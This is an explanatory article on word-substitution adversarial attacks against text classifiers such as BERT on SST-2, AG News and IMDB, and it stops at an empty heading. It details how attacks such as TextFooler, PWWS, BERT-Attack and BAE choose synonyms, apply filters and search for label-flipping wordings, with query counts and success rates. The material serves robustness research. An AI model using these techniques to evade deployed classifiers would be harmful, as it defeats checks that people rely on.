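# Word-substitution attacks on text classifiers and the measurement of robust accuracy on SST-2, AG News and IMDB

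## Text classifiers, the three benchmarks and the attacker's aim

A word-substitution attack is a procedure that swaps words in a text for similar words in order to change the output of a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into fixed categories such as positive and negative reviews. The swaps are meant to preserve the meaning, so that a human reader would still put the text in its original category. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, print a very short example. A film reviewer had written "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and the classifier labelled the sentence negative. When the attack changed "film" to "films", the label became positive. (The caption under the example gives the change in the opposite direction, evidently by mistake.)

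Researchers run such attacks to find out how far they can rely on a classifier's accuracy when someone is free to choose the wording. They want to measure robust accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier gets right under every allowed substitution. They often use three public collections of labelled texts, SST-2 and IMDB (film reviews) and AG News (news items).

### From words to a label

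A neural network computes with numbers, so a classifier begins by replacing each word with a list of numbers, its embedding. For example, in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) built an early film-review classifier whose dictionary held 10,000 common words plus one entry for everything else. Each entry had an embedding of 128 numbers, so a 71-word review became a table of 71 rows and 128 columns. The network processed the rows in order, averaged the results, and passed the average to a final layer that produced a probability for each of the two classes.

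Inside that final layer the network first computes one number per class, the logit. A higher logit means more support for the class, but logits can be negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. For a class c with logit z_c,

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k),

where the sum runs over all the classes. Take the phrase "a moving and funny film", and suppose that a classifier gives it a logit of 2.0 for positive and −0.5 for negative. (The phrase and its numbers are invented, and the phrase will serve as an example from here on.) The exponentials are about 7.39 and 0.61, so the probability of positive is 7.39 / 8.00, or 92%. The classifier's label is simply the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit. Doubling both logits would raise the 92% to over 99% and leave the label as it was.

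Training sets the network's parameters, which are the embeddings and all its other adjustable numbers. For each training text, a formula called the loss measures how badly the classifier did, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. This procedure does not require "film" and "films" to have the same effect on the logits. Each word has its own embedding, and if one appeared with praise more often than the other in the training texts, the parameters can reflect that difference.

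Most of the results on word substitution concern BERT, a network that Google researchers first trained to fill in missing words in a large body of text. Other researchers then continue the training on a particular task, which is called fine-tuning. The common base version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. BERT splits rare words into pieces, and each layer uses the surrounding text to recompute the numbers for each word or piece, so swapping one word can change the numbers for every other word in the sentence. As before, the network then computes logits, applies softmax and outputs a label.

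### SST-2, AG News and IMDB

SST-2 is the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. To build the treebank, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, split 11,855 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews into phrases and asked three people to rate each phrase on a sliding scale from very negative to very positive. SST-2 leaves out the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the total. Many researchers now take the dataset from *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of language tasks. The GLUE training file is almost ten times as large as the original because it also contains labelled phrases cut from the sentences. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) lists the exact sizes of the GLUE version.

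AG News is a topic task with four classes: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built it from a web corpus of 496,835 articles by keeping the four largest categories and using only each article's title and short description. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), an earlier version of the same work, lists 30,000 training and 1,900 test items for each class. IMDB, which Stanford's official page calls the *Large Movie Review Dataset*, consists of whole reviews rather than single sentences. It contains only "highly polar" reviews, so lukewarm ones are missing here too.

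The texts differ greatly in length. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which compares defences, gives averages of 44 words for AG News and 208 for IMDB. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the TextFooler attack, gives 43 and 215. It also gives an average of 20 words for another set of Rotten Tomatoes sentences, which is a fair guide to the length of those in SST-2.

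| Dataset | Classes | Training texts | Validation texts | Test texts | Average words | Split sizes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, original | 2 | 6,920 | 872 | 1,821 | about 20 | Socher and colleagues |
| SST-2, GLUE | 2 | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821, labels hidden | about 20 in full sentences | *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* |
| AG News | 4 | 120,000 | none supplied | 7,600 | 44 | Zhang and colleagues |
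| IMDB | 2 | 25,000 | none supplied | 25,000 | 208 | Stanford |

A longer text gives an attacker more words to swap, and it also makes the same number of swaps a smaller percentage of the text. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) changed an average of 4.4% of the words in IMDB reviews and 15.4% in AG News items. At average lengths of 215 and 43 words, that is roughly nine words per review and seven per news item, so the two attacks differed less in number of words than in percentage.

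For AG News and IMDB, researchers usually attack a random sample of 1,000 test texts rather than the whole test set, because attacking one text can take hundreds of queries to the classifier. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, for instance, Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy, the share of unaltered texts classified correctly, on the whole test set but ran their attacks on 1,000 texts. The sample may be harder or easier than the full test set. Before any attack, the BERT classifier that Jin and colleagues targeted scored 92.2% on the full IMDB test set and 90.9% on the 1,000 reviews they drew from it.

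Researchers using SST-2 must also choose between two test sets. The more convenient is GLUE's set of 872 validation sentences, which has to serve as the test set because, as *EmbBERT* (2025) explains, GLUE publishes labels only for its training and validation sentences. The original treebank includes test labels, and Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, attacked all 1,821 of its test sentences. Results labelled "SST-2" may therefore describe entirely different sentences and differ in precision. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of sampling error is about ±3.3 percentage points on 872 sentences and ±2.3 points on 1,821. Some published differences between defences are no bigger than these margins.

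### The attacker's aim

Write x for the original text, made up of the words w_1 to w_L, and y for its correct label. Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives. The attacker wants an altered text x′ for which

f(x′) ≠ y and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε.

Sim measures the similarity between two texts, and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. Li and colleagues state the aim this way in their comparison of defences. Jin and colleagues instead require the new label to differ from the classifier's original one. The two versions are equivalent when the original label was correct, and there is little point in attacking a text that the classifier already gets wrong.

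Without the similarity condition, an attacker could replace a positive review with a negative one and count the changed label as a success. Every word swap is visible, whereas a change to an image can be too small to notice, so researchers have to decide which swaps count as similar, and no single rule is generally accepted.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, a software library of attacks, describe any attack by four components. For word substitution they come to the following:

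- The goal is the change of output that counts as success. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label and a targeted attack wants a particular one. The distinction disappears on SST-2 and IMDB, where there is only one wrong label, but an AG News item about sport could go to any of three wrong classes.
- The substitution sets list, for each word, the words that the attack may put in its place. The word itself belongs to its own set, which is how a word stays unchanged.
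- The constraints are tests that the altered text must pass, such as a minimum similarity to the original, a matching part of speech, or a maximum share of changed words.
- The search is the rule for choosing which of the permitted texts to try, and in what order.

An attacker might be allowed to replace three words in the phrase "a moving and funny film". "Moving" may become "touching" or "stirring", "funny" may become "amusing" or "comical", and "film" may become "movie" or "picture". Function words such as "a" and "and" stay fixed, as they do in the TextAttack library's attacks. Each replaceable word has three options, including the original, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 variants, including the original phrase. These 27 texts form the perturbation space, the set of all texts that the substitution sets and constraints allow. If a constraint limits the attacker to changing two words, 19 of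 the 27 remain.

A person could check 27 variants by hand, but an AG News item of 44 words with three options for every word would have 3^44 variants, about 10^21, and real substitution sets often hold dozens of words. An attack therefore has to search for a successful variant without checking them all, so a failed search doesn't prove that none exists.

Separating the components also makes it possible to explain why one attack beats another. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than an older attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) because its constraints were looser. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, the older search succeeded more often.

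### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know about the classifier. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole network, including its parameters, and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each input number would change the output. Gradients are less useful for attacking text because they give a direction in which to move a word's embedding, and the result will almost never be the embedding of a real word. Papernot and colleagues therefore searched the dictionary for the word whose embedding lay closest to the right direction.

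The other settings are black-box, meaning the attacker can only submit texts and see the classifier's output. Each submission is a query. In a score-based attack, the output includes the probability or logit of each class. Suppose the attacker changes "funny" to "comical" and the example classifier's probability for positive drops from 92% to 71%. The label is still positive, but the attacker has learned that this swap helps and can build on it. TextFooler and BERT-Attack both use such changes in the scores.

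A hard-label attack sees only the predicted label. If the same swap left the label at "positive", the attacker would learn almost nothing from it. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, showed that an attack can still succeed under this restriction. More recent work also limits the number of queries, as *PivotAttack* (2026) does in its definition of the setting. The difference between the two black-box settings affects measurement, because a defence that only makes the probabilities uninformative will hamper a score-based attack without making the classifier's labels any more reliable.

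### From 2016 to the standard attacks

The white-box attack by Papernot and colleagues made their classifier mislabel all 2,000 of its training reviews by changing about nine words in each, but it did not check whether the changes preserved the meaning. One altered review read "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", where "Excellent" had replaced "I". Two years later Alzantot and colleagues restricted the swaps to near-synonyms and used only the classifier's predictions and confidence scores. Replacing "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", along with two milder swaps, changed the predicted label of one IMDB review from negative to positive. Their attack succeeded on 97% of the correctly classified reviews they tried, and 92.3% of the answers from 20 volunteers still matched the original label. That classifier was a small network of an older type, but BERT was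 also vulnerable. TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB and from 94.2% to 12.5% on AG News. In 2020 BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to propose the replacement words, lowered these figures to 11.4% and 10.6%. Researchers have published many attacks since, but the tests have changed much less. In 2025 Wang and Lin still evaluated defences with TextFooler and TextBugger, a 2018 method that also misspells words. They explained that the two widely used attack libraries contained no attack developed after 2020.

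## How replacement words are proposed and filtered

An attack builds its substitution sets by taking candidates for each word from some source, then applying constraints, often called filters in this role, to discard the unsuitable ones. The usual sources are word vectors, the lexical databases WordNet and HowNet, and language models that predict missing words. All of them produce some words that change the meaning, but their errors differ, so a filter that works well for one source may work poorly for another.

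### Neighbours in counter-fitted vectors

Each word's embedding is a vector, and two words are usually compared by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. To replace "funny", an attacker could look up the words with the highest cosine to it.

Ordinary embeddings are a poor guide to synonyms because they reflect the contexts in which words occur, and antonyms occur in nearly the same contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) reports that in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the word closest to "east" was "west", and the five closest to "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

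Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts existing vectors with the help of lists of known synonyms and antonyms. Write v for a word's old vector, v′ for its new one, and d for the distance between two vectors, defined as 1 minus their cosine. The procedure looks for new vectors that minimise the sum of three penalties:

- Each pair of antonyms adds max(0, 1 − d(v′_u, v′_w)), which pushes the two vectors apart until they are at right angles.
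- Each pair of synonyms adds d(v′_u, v′_w), which pulls the two vectors together until they point the same way.
- Each pair of words that started within a distance of 0.2 adds max(0, d(v′_i, v′_j) − d(v_i, v_j)). This keeps old neighbours from drifting apart, and so preserves most of what the vectors had captured from text.

Two words with a cosine similarity of 0.7 have a distance of 0.3. They add a penalty of 0.7 if they are listed as antonyms and 0.3 if they are listed as synonyms. Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. Afterwards, the five words closest to "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

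TextFooler's candidate replacements for a word are its 50 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space. The unsuitable candidates are mostly related words that are not synonyms. Counter-fitting adjusts the word vectors using lists of synonyms and antonyms, but these lists do not cover every misleading pair. After counter-fitting, "groom" and "bride" still ranked as too similar, as did "dinner" and "breakfast". The neighbours of "British" then included "London" and "BBC", which would be bad replacements in a news item. Each word also has only one vector for all its senses, and the lookup does not take the rest of the sentence into account. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler had turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction", and a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

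### WordNet and HowNet

WordNet is a large database of English in which lexicographers grouped words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) used it for an attack called PWWS in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. The attack takes all of a word's WordNet synonyms as candidate replacements. For a name, it also adds as a candidate the most frequent name of the same type, such as another place, that never appears in texts of the correct class. Changing a place name in a news item makes it report a different event, though Ren and colleagues regard such a replacement as a slight change of meaning.

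Some WordNet swaps are sound, such as "atomic" for "nuclear" in an AG News item. The typical error is choosing a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. In *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (Chiramal and Soh, 2025), PWWS changed "make the formula feel fresh" to "crap the formula feel fresh". It also changed a director's "tremendous skill" to "terrible skill", presumably because both adjectives can mean "extreme". A subtler error is choosing a synonym with the wrong connotation. One successful attack that Ren and colleagues report replaced "funny" with "laughable" in a positive review, but "laughable" is usually an insult to a film.

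HowNet describes meanings with a fixed stock of about 2,000 labels called sememes, which are meant to be the smallest units of meaning. It covers more than 100,000 English and Chinese words and labels each sense separately. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), Zang, Qi and colleagues let one word replace another if both have the same part of speech and a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other. They argue that this is a good compromise between word vectors and language models, which supply any number of candidates but let in antonyms, and WordNet, which lists few synonyms for most words and none for many proper nouns.

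The matching rule can still propose words for the wrong sense, because the sense two words share may not be the one used in the text. For example, the sense of "film" that means a thin layer could bring words for coatings into a film review. Two senses can also have the same labels without meaning quite the same thing, because there are so few labels for so many words. A wrong sense can reverse a review's sentiment as thoroughly as an antonym can, as "terrible skill" shows. This can happen even if sememes and synonym lists both avoid the antonym problem, as Zang and colleagues hold.

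### Predictions of a masked language model

BERT was trained to fill in missing words, so it can propose words that fit a given sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the word under attack and takes BERT's 50 most probable fillers. These usually suit the grammar and context, but BERT predicts them without the hidden word, so they may not share its meaning. In the paper's example, BERT may propose "bad" to replace "good" in "the food was good".

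BERT-Attack, by Li and colleagues, leaves the word to be replaced visible while BERT makes its predictions, which steers them towards similar words. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Leaving words visible also takes less compute, because a single run of BERT yields candidates for every position. Rare words need an extra step, since BERT splits them into pieces. With 48 predictions per piece, a two-piece word has 48² = 2,304 possible replacements, which the attack ranks by the probability BERT assigns to each combination.

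The language model can propose antonyms even when the original word is left unmasked, so Li and colleagues remove them with a synonym dictionary in sentiment tasks. The TextAttack library lists no antonym check among its constraints for BERT-Attack, so on SST-2 and IMDB it could count an attack as successful when the substitution has changed the opinion the text expresses.

Words that fit the context better do not always make a stronger attack. On a set of Rotten Tomatoes sentences, TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 85.3% to 30.7%, while the word-replacing version of BAE cut it only to 44.1%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that words proposed by BERT may not shift the internal representations of a classifier also built on BERT. The two attacks also used different filters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the proposed words.

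### The filters

A word-vector filter requires a minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of the original word and its replacement, usually in the counter-fitted space. It removes most antonyms and unrelated words regardless of their source, but it does not use the context, so it cannot exclude replacements that fit the wrong sense of the original word.

A sentence encoder, usually the Universal Sentence Encoder, is meant to filter out substitutions that change a passage's meaning. It turns a whole passage into a single vector, and the filter requires a minimum similarity between the vectors of the two passages. One wrong word in a 200-word review barely changes the vector, so TextFooler compares only a 15-word window around the change. It also compares each new text with the text just before the latest swap, not with the original, so the meaning can drift further at every step. TextAttack's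 version skips the test for texts shorter than the window, so many SST-2 sentences get no sentence-level check. Encoder similarity can also differ from human judgment. The BAE variant that both inserts and replaces words scored higher on encoder similarity than the variant that only replaces them, but people found its sentences less natural.

A part-of-speech filter helps keep sentences grammatical by requiring each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word. TextFooler also lets nouns and verbs replace each other, so it can replace "offers" with "citations". Garg and Ramakrishnan found this swap in a TextFooler output that began "This flick citations disparate revel". The filter does not prevent "good" from being replaced with "bad", since both are adjectives.

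Stop words are common function words that the attack is not allowed to change. TextFooler's list includes "not", "no" and "never", so the attack cannot remove a negation by replacing it. The list also contains a few content words, such as "empty", which a reviewer might well use as a criticism.

Finally, some attacks cap the share of words that may change. BERT-Attack allows 40%, or 86 words in an average IMDB review. It usually needs to change only about nine, so the cap matters only for texts that are unusually hard to attack. Li and colleagues told the developers of TextAttack that the cap was meant to save queries on those texts.

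Suppose an attacker pools candidates from several sources, gets four for each content word in "a moving and funny film", and applies TextFooler's filters. These require a word cosine of at least 0.5 and a matching part of speech, with nouns and verbs interchangeable. The cosines below are invented.

| Word | Candidate | Word cosine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| moving | touching | 0.62 | kept |
| moving | stirring | 0.56 | kept |
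| moving | relocating | 0.60 | dropped, verb for adjective |
| moving | boring | 0.10 | dropped, low cosine |
| funny | amusing | 0.80 | kept |
| funny | comical | 0.74 | kept |
| funny | odd | 0.35 | dropped, low cosine |
| funny | sad | 0.12 | dropped, low cosine |
| film | movie | 0.88 | kept |
| film | picture | 0.55 | kept |
| film | shoot | 0.38 | dropped, low cosine |
| film | book | 0.20 | dropped, low cosine |

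Without filters, each content word has five options, including itself, which makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 texts, including "a boring and sad film". The filters leave three options per word, which gives the 27 texts in the earlier example. The stop-word rule keeps "a" and "and" unchanged, and the sentence-encoder filter doesn't apply because the phrase has only five words. A 40% cap on changed words would allow two changes and leave 19 texts. Raising the word-cosine threshold to 0.7 would remove "touching", "stirring" and "picture", leaving 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 texts.

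### Thresholds and settings

Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as TextFooler's minimum cosine similarity between word embeddings, but the developers of TextAttack examined the released code, ran it, and concluded that the true value was 0.5. The older attack by Alzantot and colleagues used 0.75, which is a large part of why its constraints were tighter.

Sentence-similarity thresholds are harder to compare because some programs use the cosine of the angle θ between two sentence vectors, while others use the angular similarity, 1 − θ/π, with θ in radians. TextFooler's code was meant to require an angular similarity of at least 0.5 but left out the division by π. It required 1 − θ ≥ 0.5, which limits the angle to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. This limit corresponds to an angular similarity of 1 − 0.5/π = 0.841 and a cosine of cos(0.5) = 0.878. The error made the filter much stricter, since the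 correct formula with a threshold of 0.5 would have allowed angles of up to 90 degrees.

BAE inherited the code, and TextAttack's correction for the missing π seems to mix up the units. Garg and Ramakrishnan give a cosine threshold of 0.8. TextAttack converts this to 1 − 0.2/π = 0.936, which is an angular similarity, but applies it as a cosine. On this account, the original code would have required a cosine of cos(0.2) = 0.980. BAE's sentence filter thus has a different strength in the article, the original code and the library.

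The next table gives the settings in TextAttack, with all similarities as cosines.

| Setting | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours | WordNet synonyms | 48 BERT predictions, word visible | 50 BERT predictions, word hidden |
| Minimum word cosine | 0.5 | none | none | none |
| Minimum sentence cosine | 0.878 | none | 0.2 | 0.936 |
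| Passage compared | 15-word window | none | whole text | 15-word window |
| Part of speech | same, or noun and verb swapped | no filter | no filter | same, or noun and verb swapped |
| Stop words | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Cap on changed words | none | none | 40% | none |

Even these settings vary. TextAttack's developers chose 0.2 for BERT-Attack as a compromise, because Li and colleagues had used different thresholds for different datasets, between 0.4 and 0.7 for IMDB. TextAttack's documentation now gives a default of 8 candidates, chosen to shorten the running time, while OpenAttack, another library, uses 36. Results reported for "BERT-Attack" can therefore come from attacks that had different numbers of words to choose from.

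### The effect of one added filter

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of a single filter. They fine-tuned BERT on AG News and ran the four attacks on 1,000 test items with the settings above. Then they added TextFooler's word filter, a minimum cosine similarity of 0.5, to the other three attacks.

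| Attack | Success rate, usual settings | Success rate, word cosine at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84.99% | 84.99% (filter already present) |
| PWWS | 64.95% | 16.38% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.43% | 20.72% |
| BAE | 14.27% | 0.32% |

PWWS and BERT-Attack each lost about three quarters of their successes, and BAE lost nearly all of them. The classifier was the same throughout, so the large gain in apparent robustness came entirely from the attacker's rules. Success rates also fell sharply on Yelp, a set of business reviews, from 92.23% to 33.26% for PWWS and from 93.47% to 49.53% for BERT-Attack.

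Most of the original successes evidently relied on words that the counter-fitted vectors do not place close together. Some of the lost successes may still have been legitimate, since the filter can also discard sound synonyms. The classifier also remains vulnerable to words above the threshold, since TextFooler succeeded 85% of the time under the same filter. TextFooler has an advantage because it draws its 50 candidates from the same vector space that the filter uses to measure closeness, whereas PWWS keeps only the WordNet synonyms that pass. A cosine of 0.5 is still lenient by human standards, so Morris and colleagues raised the thresholds in TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler.

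The sentence filter seems to be poor at catching wrong words. BAE's strict threshold limited its success rate to 14.27%, but the word filter then removed almost all the swaps in those successful attacks. Two passages can evidently have very similar sentence vectors even when the swapped words have very different meanings.

### Candidates in recent work

Newer attacks often take their replacement words from old sources. Chiramal and Soh's 2025 attack chooses which words to replace with LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributed to a classifier's decision, but it takes the replacements from WordNet. For "Poor stability" it produced "hapless stability", "short stability" and "inadequate stability", of which only the last is natural English. Of 12 variants made from one short text, 11 fooled a BERT classifier. Fewer worked against three related networks: four fooled Funnel, one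 fooled RoBERTa and none fooled DistilBERT. One text is too little to rank the networks, but the replacements plainly still show the wrong-sense problem seen in 2019. Defence research also relies on old sources, since TextFooler, still a standard test in 2025, takes its candidates from a vector method published in 2016.

An attacker can also get replacement words from a generative language model by giving it the whole sentence and asking for synonyms that keep the sentiment. This request directly addresses the problem of candidates that have the wrong sense or are antonyms. The replies still need filtering because some may not meet the request. They can also differ between requests, so the attacker has to save the lists to let others test a classifier on the same substitution sets.

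BAE uses BERT to generate new candidates from the altered text after each swap, so the options for "film" can depend on whether "funny" has become "comical". This means that multiplying the sizes of fixed candidate sets, as in 3 × 3 × 3, no longer gives the size of the perturbation space. TextFooler's neighbours and WordNet's synonyms do not change after a swap, and BERT-Attack, as Li and colleagues describe it, makes all its predictions from the original text.

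## How an attack searches for a combination that changes the label

Even a short text usually has too many variants for an attacker to try them all. Before any constraints on the whole text are applied, the number of variants is the product of the sizes of the words' substitution sets, each of which includes the original word. If W words have T substitutes each, there are (T + 1)^W variants.

Zang and colleagues counted an average of about 3 WordNet substitutes and 11 HowNet substitutes per word on SST-2. A sentence with eight replaceable words therefore has 4^8 = 65,536 variants with WordNet and 12^8, or about 430 million, with HowNet. Testing all the HowNet variants of that sentence at 1,000 queries a second would take about five days. An IMDB review with 100 replaceable words and 14 substitutes for each has a number of variants that is 118 digits long.

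Attacks therefore search by rules of thumb. A score-based attack follows the probability of the correct class and favours whichever text lowers it most.

### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler searches greedily, taking the best option at each step and never reconsidering earlier choices. Jin and colleagues describe the attack as follows.

1. Submit the original text x and record p_y(x), the probability of the correct class y.
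2. Delete each word in turn and submit what is left. The importance of word w_i is I_i = p_y(x) − p_y(x without w_i). If the deletion alone changes the label, add the rise in the probability of the new class.
3. Sort the words by importance and drop the stop words.
4. Take the most important word left, put each of its candidates into the current text, and submit those texts that pass the filters.
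5. If any of them changes the label, return the one most similar to the original and stop.
6. Otherwise keep the candidate with the lowest p_y, provided that it improves on the current text, and go on to the next word. The attack fails when no words remain.

Ranking the words takes one query per word, and trying to replace a word takes one query per surviving candidate. The total grows roughly in proportion to text length. Against BERT, TextFooler used an average of 166 queries on 20-word Rotten Tomatoes sentences, 357 on AG News and 1,134 on IMDB.

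BERT-Attack works the same way, except that it masks each word instead of deleting it and measures the drop in the logit instead of the probability. Li and colleagues report that it uses an average of 213 queries on AG News and 454 on IMDB.

### The combined score of PWWS

TextFooler ranks words by how much the classifier depends on them. This can put a word first even though none of its substitutes does any harm. PWWS, the WordNet attack by Ren and colleagues, also takes the available substitutes into account. For each word it computes two quantities from the original text:

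- The saliency S_i is the fall in p_y when a token for "unknown word" replaces w_i.
- The gain ΔP_i is the fall in p_y when the best substitute replaces w_i. Finding it takes one query per candidate.

The attack ranks the words by

H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i

and then makes the chosen swaps in that order until the label changes. The saliency has less influence on the ranking than the formula may suggest. The softmax weights of two words differ by a factor of exp(S_i − S_j), and since the saliencies of two words cannot differ by more than 1, this factor is at most e, about 2.7. A word with three times the gain of another always comes first.

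The order in which an attack replaces words mainly affects how many it has to change. Ren and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network on IMDB, using WordNet synonyms throughout. Replacing words in reading order cut the network's accuracy from 86.55% to 10.00% and changed 15.06% of the words. PWWS cut it to 5.50% and changed only 3.81%. Jin and colleagues seem to have found a much larger effect. BERT's accuracy on AG News fell to 12.5% when they chose words by importance, but only to 80.8% when they chose words at random. However, they held the share of changed words fixed, so the random attack could not compensate by changing more words.

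### A greedy search that misses

Greedy search can fail when two swaps matter only in combination. Take the phrase "a moving and funny film" again, where "moving" can become "touching" or "stirring", "funny" can become "amusing" or "comical", and "film" can become "movie" or "picture". Suppose the classifier gives the following invented probabilities.

| Stage | Text submitted | Probability of positive |
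|---|---|---|
| Start | a moving and funny film | 92% |
| Ranking | a moving and film | 60% |
| Ranking | a and funny film | 80% |
| Ranking | a moving and funny | 88% |
| Replace "funny" | a moving and amusing film | 88% |
| Replace "funny" | a moving and comical film | 71%, kept |
| Replace "moving" | a stirring and comical film | 69% |
| Replace "moving" | a touching and comical film | 66%, kept |
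| Replace "film" | a touching and comical movie | 64% |
| Replace "film" | a touching and comical picture | 58%, kept |

TextFooler also uses two queries to test deleting "a" and "and" before it excludes them as stop words. After 12 queries it has no words left to try, and the label is still positive.

Suppose that "a stirring and amusing film" would score 41%, which would make the label negative. On its own, "stirring" lowers the original 92% to 87%, and "amusing" lowers it to 88%. If the two effects added up, the pair would score 83%. The search never tries the pair, because it chooses "comical" in the first round and doesn't change that word again.

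PWWS would fail in the same way. Suppose the other single swaps give 84% for "touching", 85% for "picture" and 90% for "movie", and that replacing a word with the unknown-word token has the same effect as deleting it. The best gains are then 0.21 for "funny", 0.08 for "moving" and 0.07 for "film". Multiplying them by exp(0.32), exp(0.12) and exp(0.04) gives 0.29, 0.09 and 0.07, so PWWS swaps in "comical", "touching" and "picture", in that order, and also stops at 58%.

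### Beam, genetic and swarm search

Beam search reduces the risk of an early mistake by keeping several texts at once. In each round it tries every substitute at every position in each text it holds, and keeps the b best results. With b = 4, the example search would keep the four texts that substitute "comical", "touching", "picture" or "stirring" after the first round. In the second round it would combine "stirring" with "amusing" and succeed, after trying at most 18 of the 27 texts. With b = 1, beam search becomes a full greedy search, which compares all the positions again in every round instead of ranking them once, but would still fail on this example.

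A genetic algorithm keeps a larger population and combines its members. Alzantot and colleagues start with 60 copies of the text and change one word in each. The attack picks the word's position at random, favouring words with many near neighbours, tries up to four replacements and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the wrong class. If no copy has changed the label, the best one passes unaltered into the next generation, and children fill the other places. Each child takes every word at random from one of two parents, which are drawn with a probability proportional to their success so far. The attack then changes one more word in each child and repeats the process for up to 20 generations. With up to four replacements for each of 60 texts over 20 generations, the changes alone can take 4,800 queries.

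On IMDB this attack succeeded 97% of the time, against 52% for a baseline that made one such change after another to a single text. The baseline chose its positions at random, so this result does not show how genetic search compares with TextFooler. A search that uses a population can also miss some combinations. In the example, the first generation would contain only the substitutes "comical", "touching" and "picture", because each change takes the best word available at its position.

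Particle swarm optimisation, which Zang and colleagues adapted to text, makes its first swaps at random, so some of its 60 texts, called particles, would contain "stirring" and others "amusing". The search stores the best text each particle has reached so far and the best one reached by the whole swarm. In every round, a particle may move towards its own best text and then towards the swarm's by copying some of the words that differ. Over the run, the chance of a move towards its own best falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while the chance of a move towards the swarm's best rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the particles explore first and converge later. After these moves, the search may also swap one of the particle's words at random, with probability max(0, 1 − 2m), where m is the share of words already changed, so these random swaps stop once half of the words differ from the original.

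Zang and colleagues compared three searches on BERT, all with WordNet synonyms. PWWS-style greedy search succeeded on 64.6% of SST-2 sentences and 73.0% of IMDB reviews. Genetic search succeeded on 78.4% and 92.9%, and swarm search on 80.9% and 96.2%. They used only texts of 10 to 100 words, so the IMDB figures exclude most reviews of typical length.

These gains require many queries. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) ran the searches with identical substitution sets and constraints. The table gives their results for BERT with HowNet substitutes, on Rotten Tomatoes sentences and on the much longer Yelp reviews. In the growth column, W is the number of words, T the number of substitutes per word, p the population and g the number of generations. The query counts are averages over successful attacks only.

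| Search | Queries grow with | Success, Rotten Tomatoes | Queries | Success, Yelp | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random order | W × T | 48.8% | 49 | 72.3% | 279 |
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | W × T | 53.6% | 59 | 91.9% | 364 |
| Greedy, ranked as in PWWS | W × T | 73.6% | 205 | 95.1% | 1,300 |
| Full greedy | W² × T | 78.6% | 214 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Beam, b = 8 | b × W² × T | 81.2% | 632 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
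| Genetic | g × p × T | 80.0% | 1,670 | 89.3% | 11,015 |
| Swarm | g × p × W × T | 82.4% | 2,039 | 96.6% | 62,346 |

Ranking words by deletion scores 25 points lower than full greedy search on short sentences, but almost the same on Yelp, where it needs a tenth of the queries. This is probably because the limit on whole-text similarity allows only a few swaps in a short sentence, so one poor choice can rule out any more. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and greedy search with a word ranking for longer ones. They see little reason to use the genetic algorithm, because it took more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 tests and succeeded more often in only one.

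### Gradient-guided search

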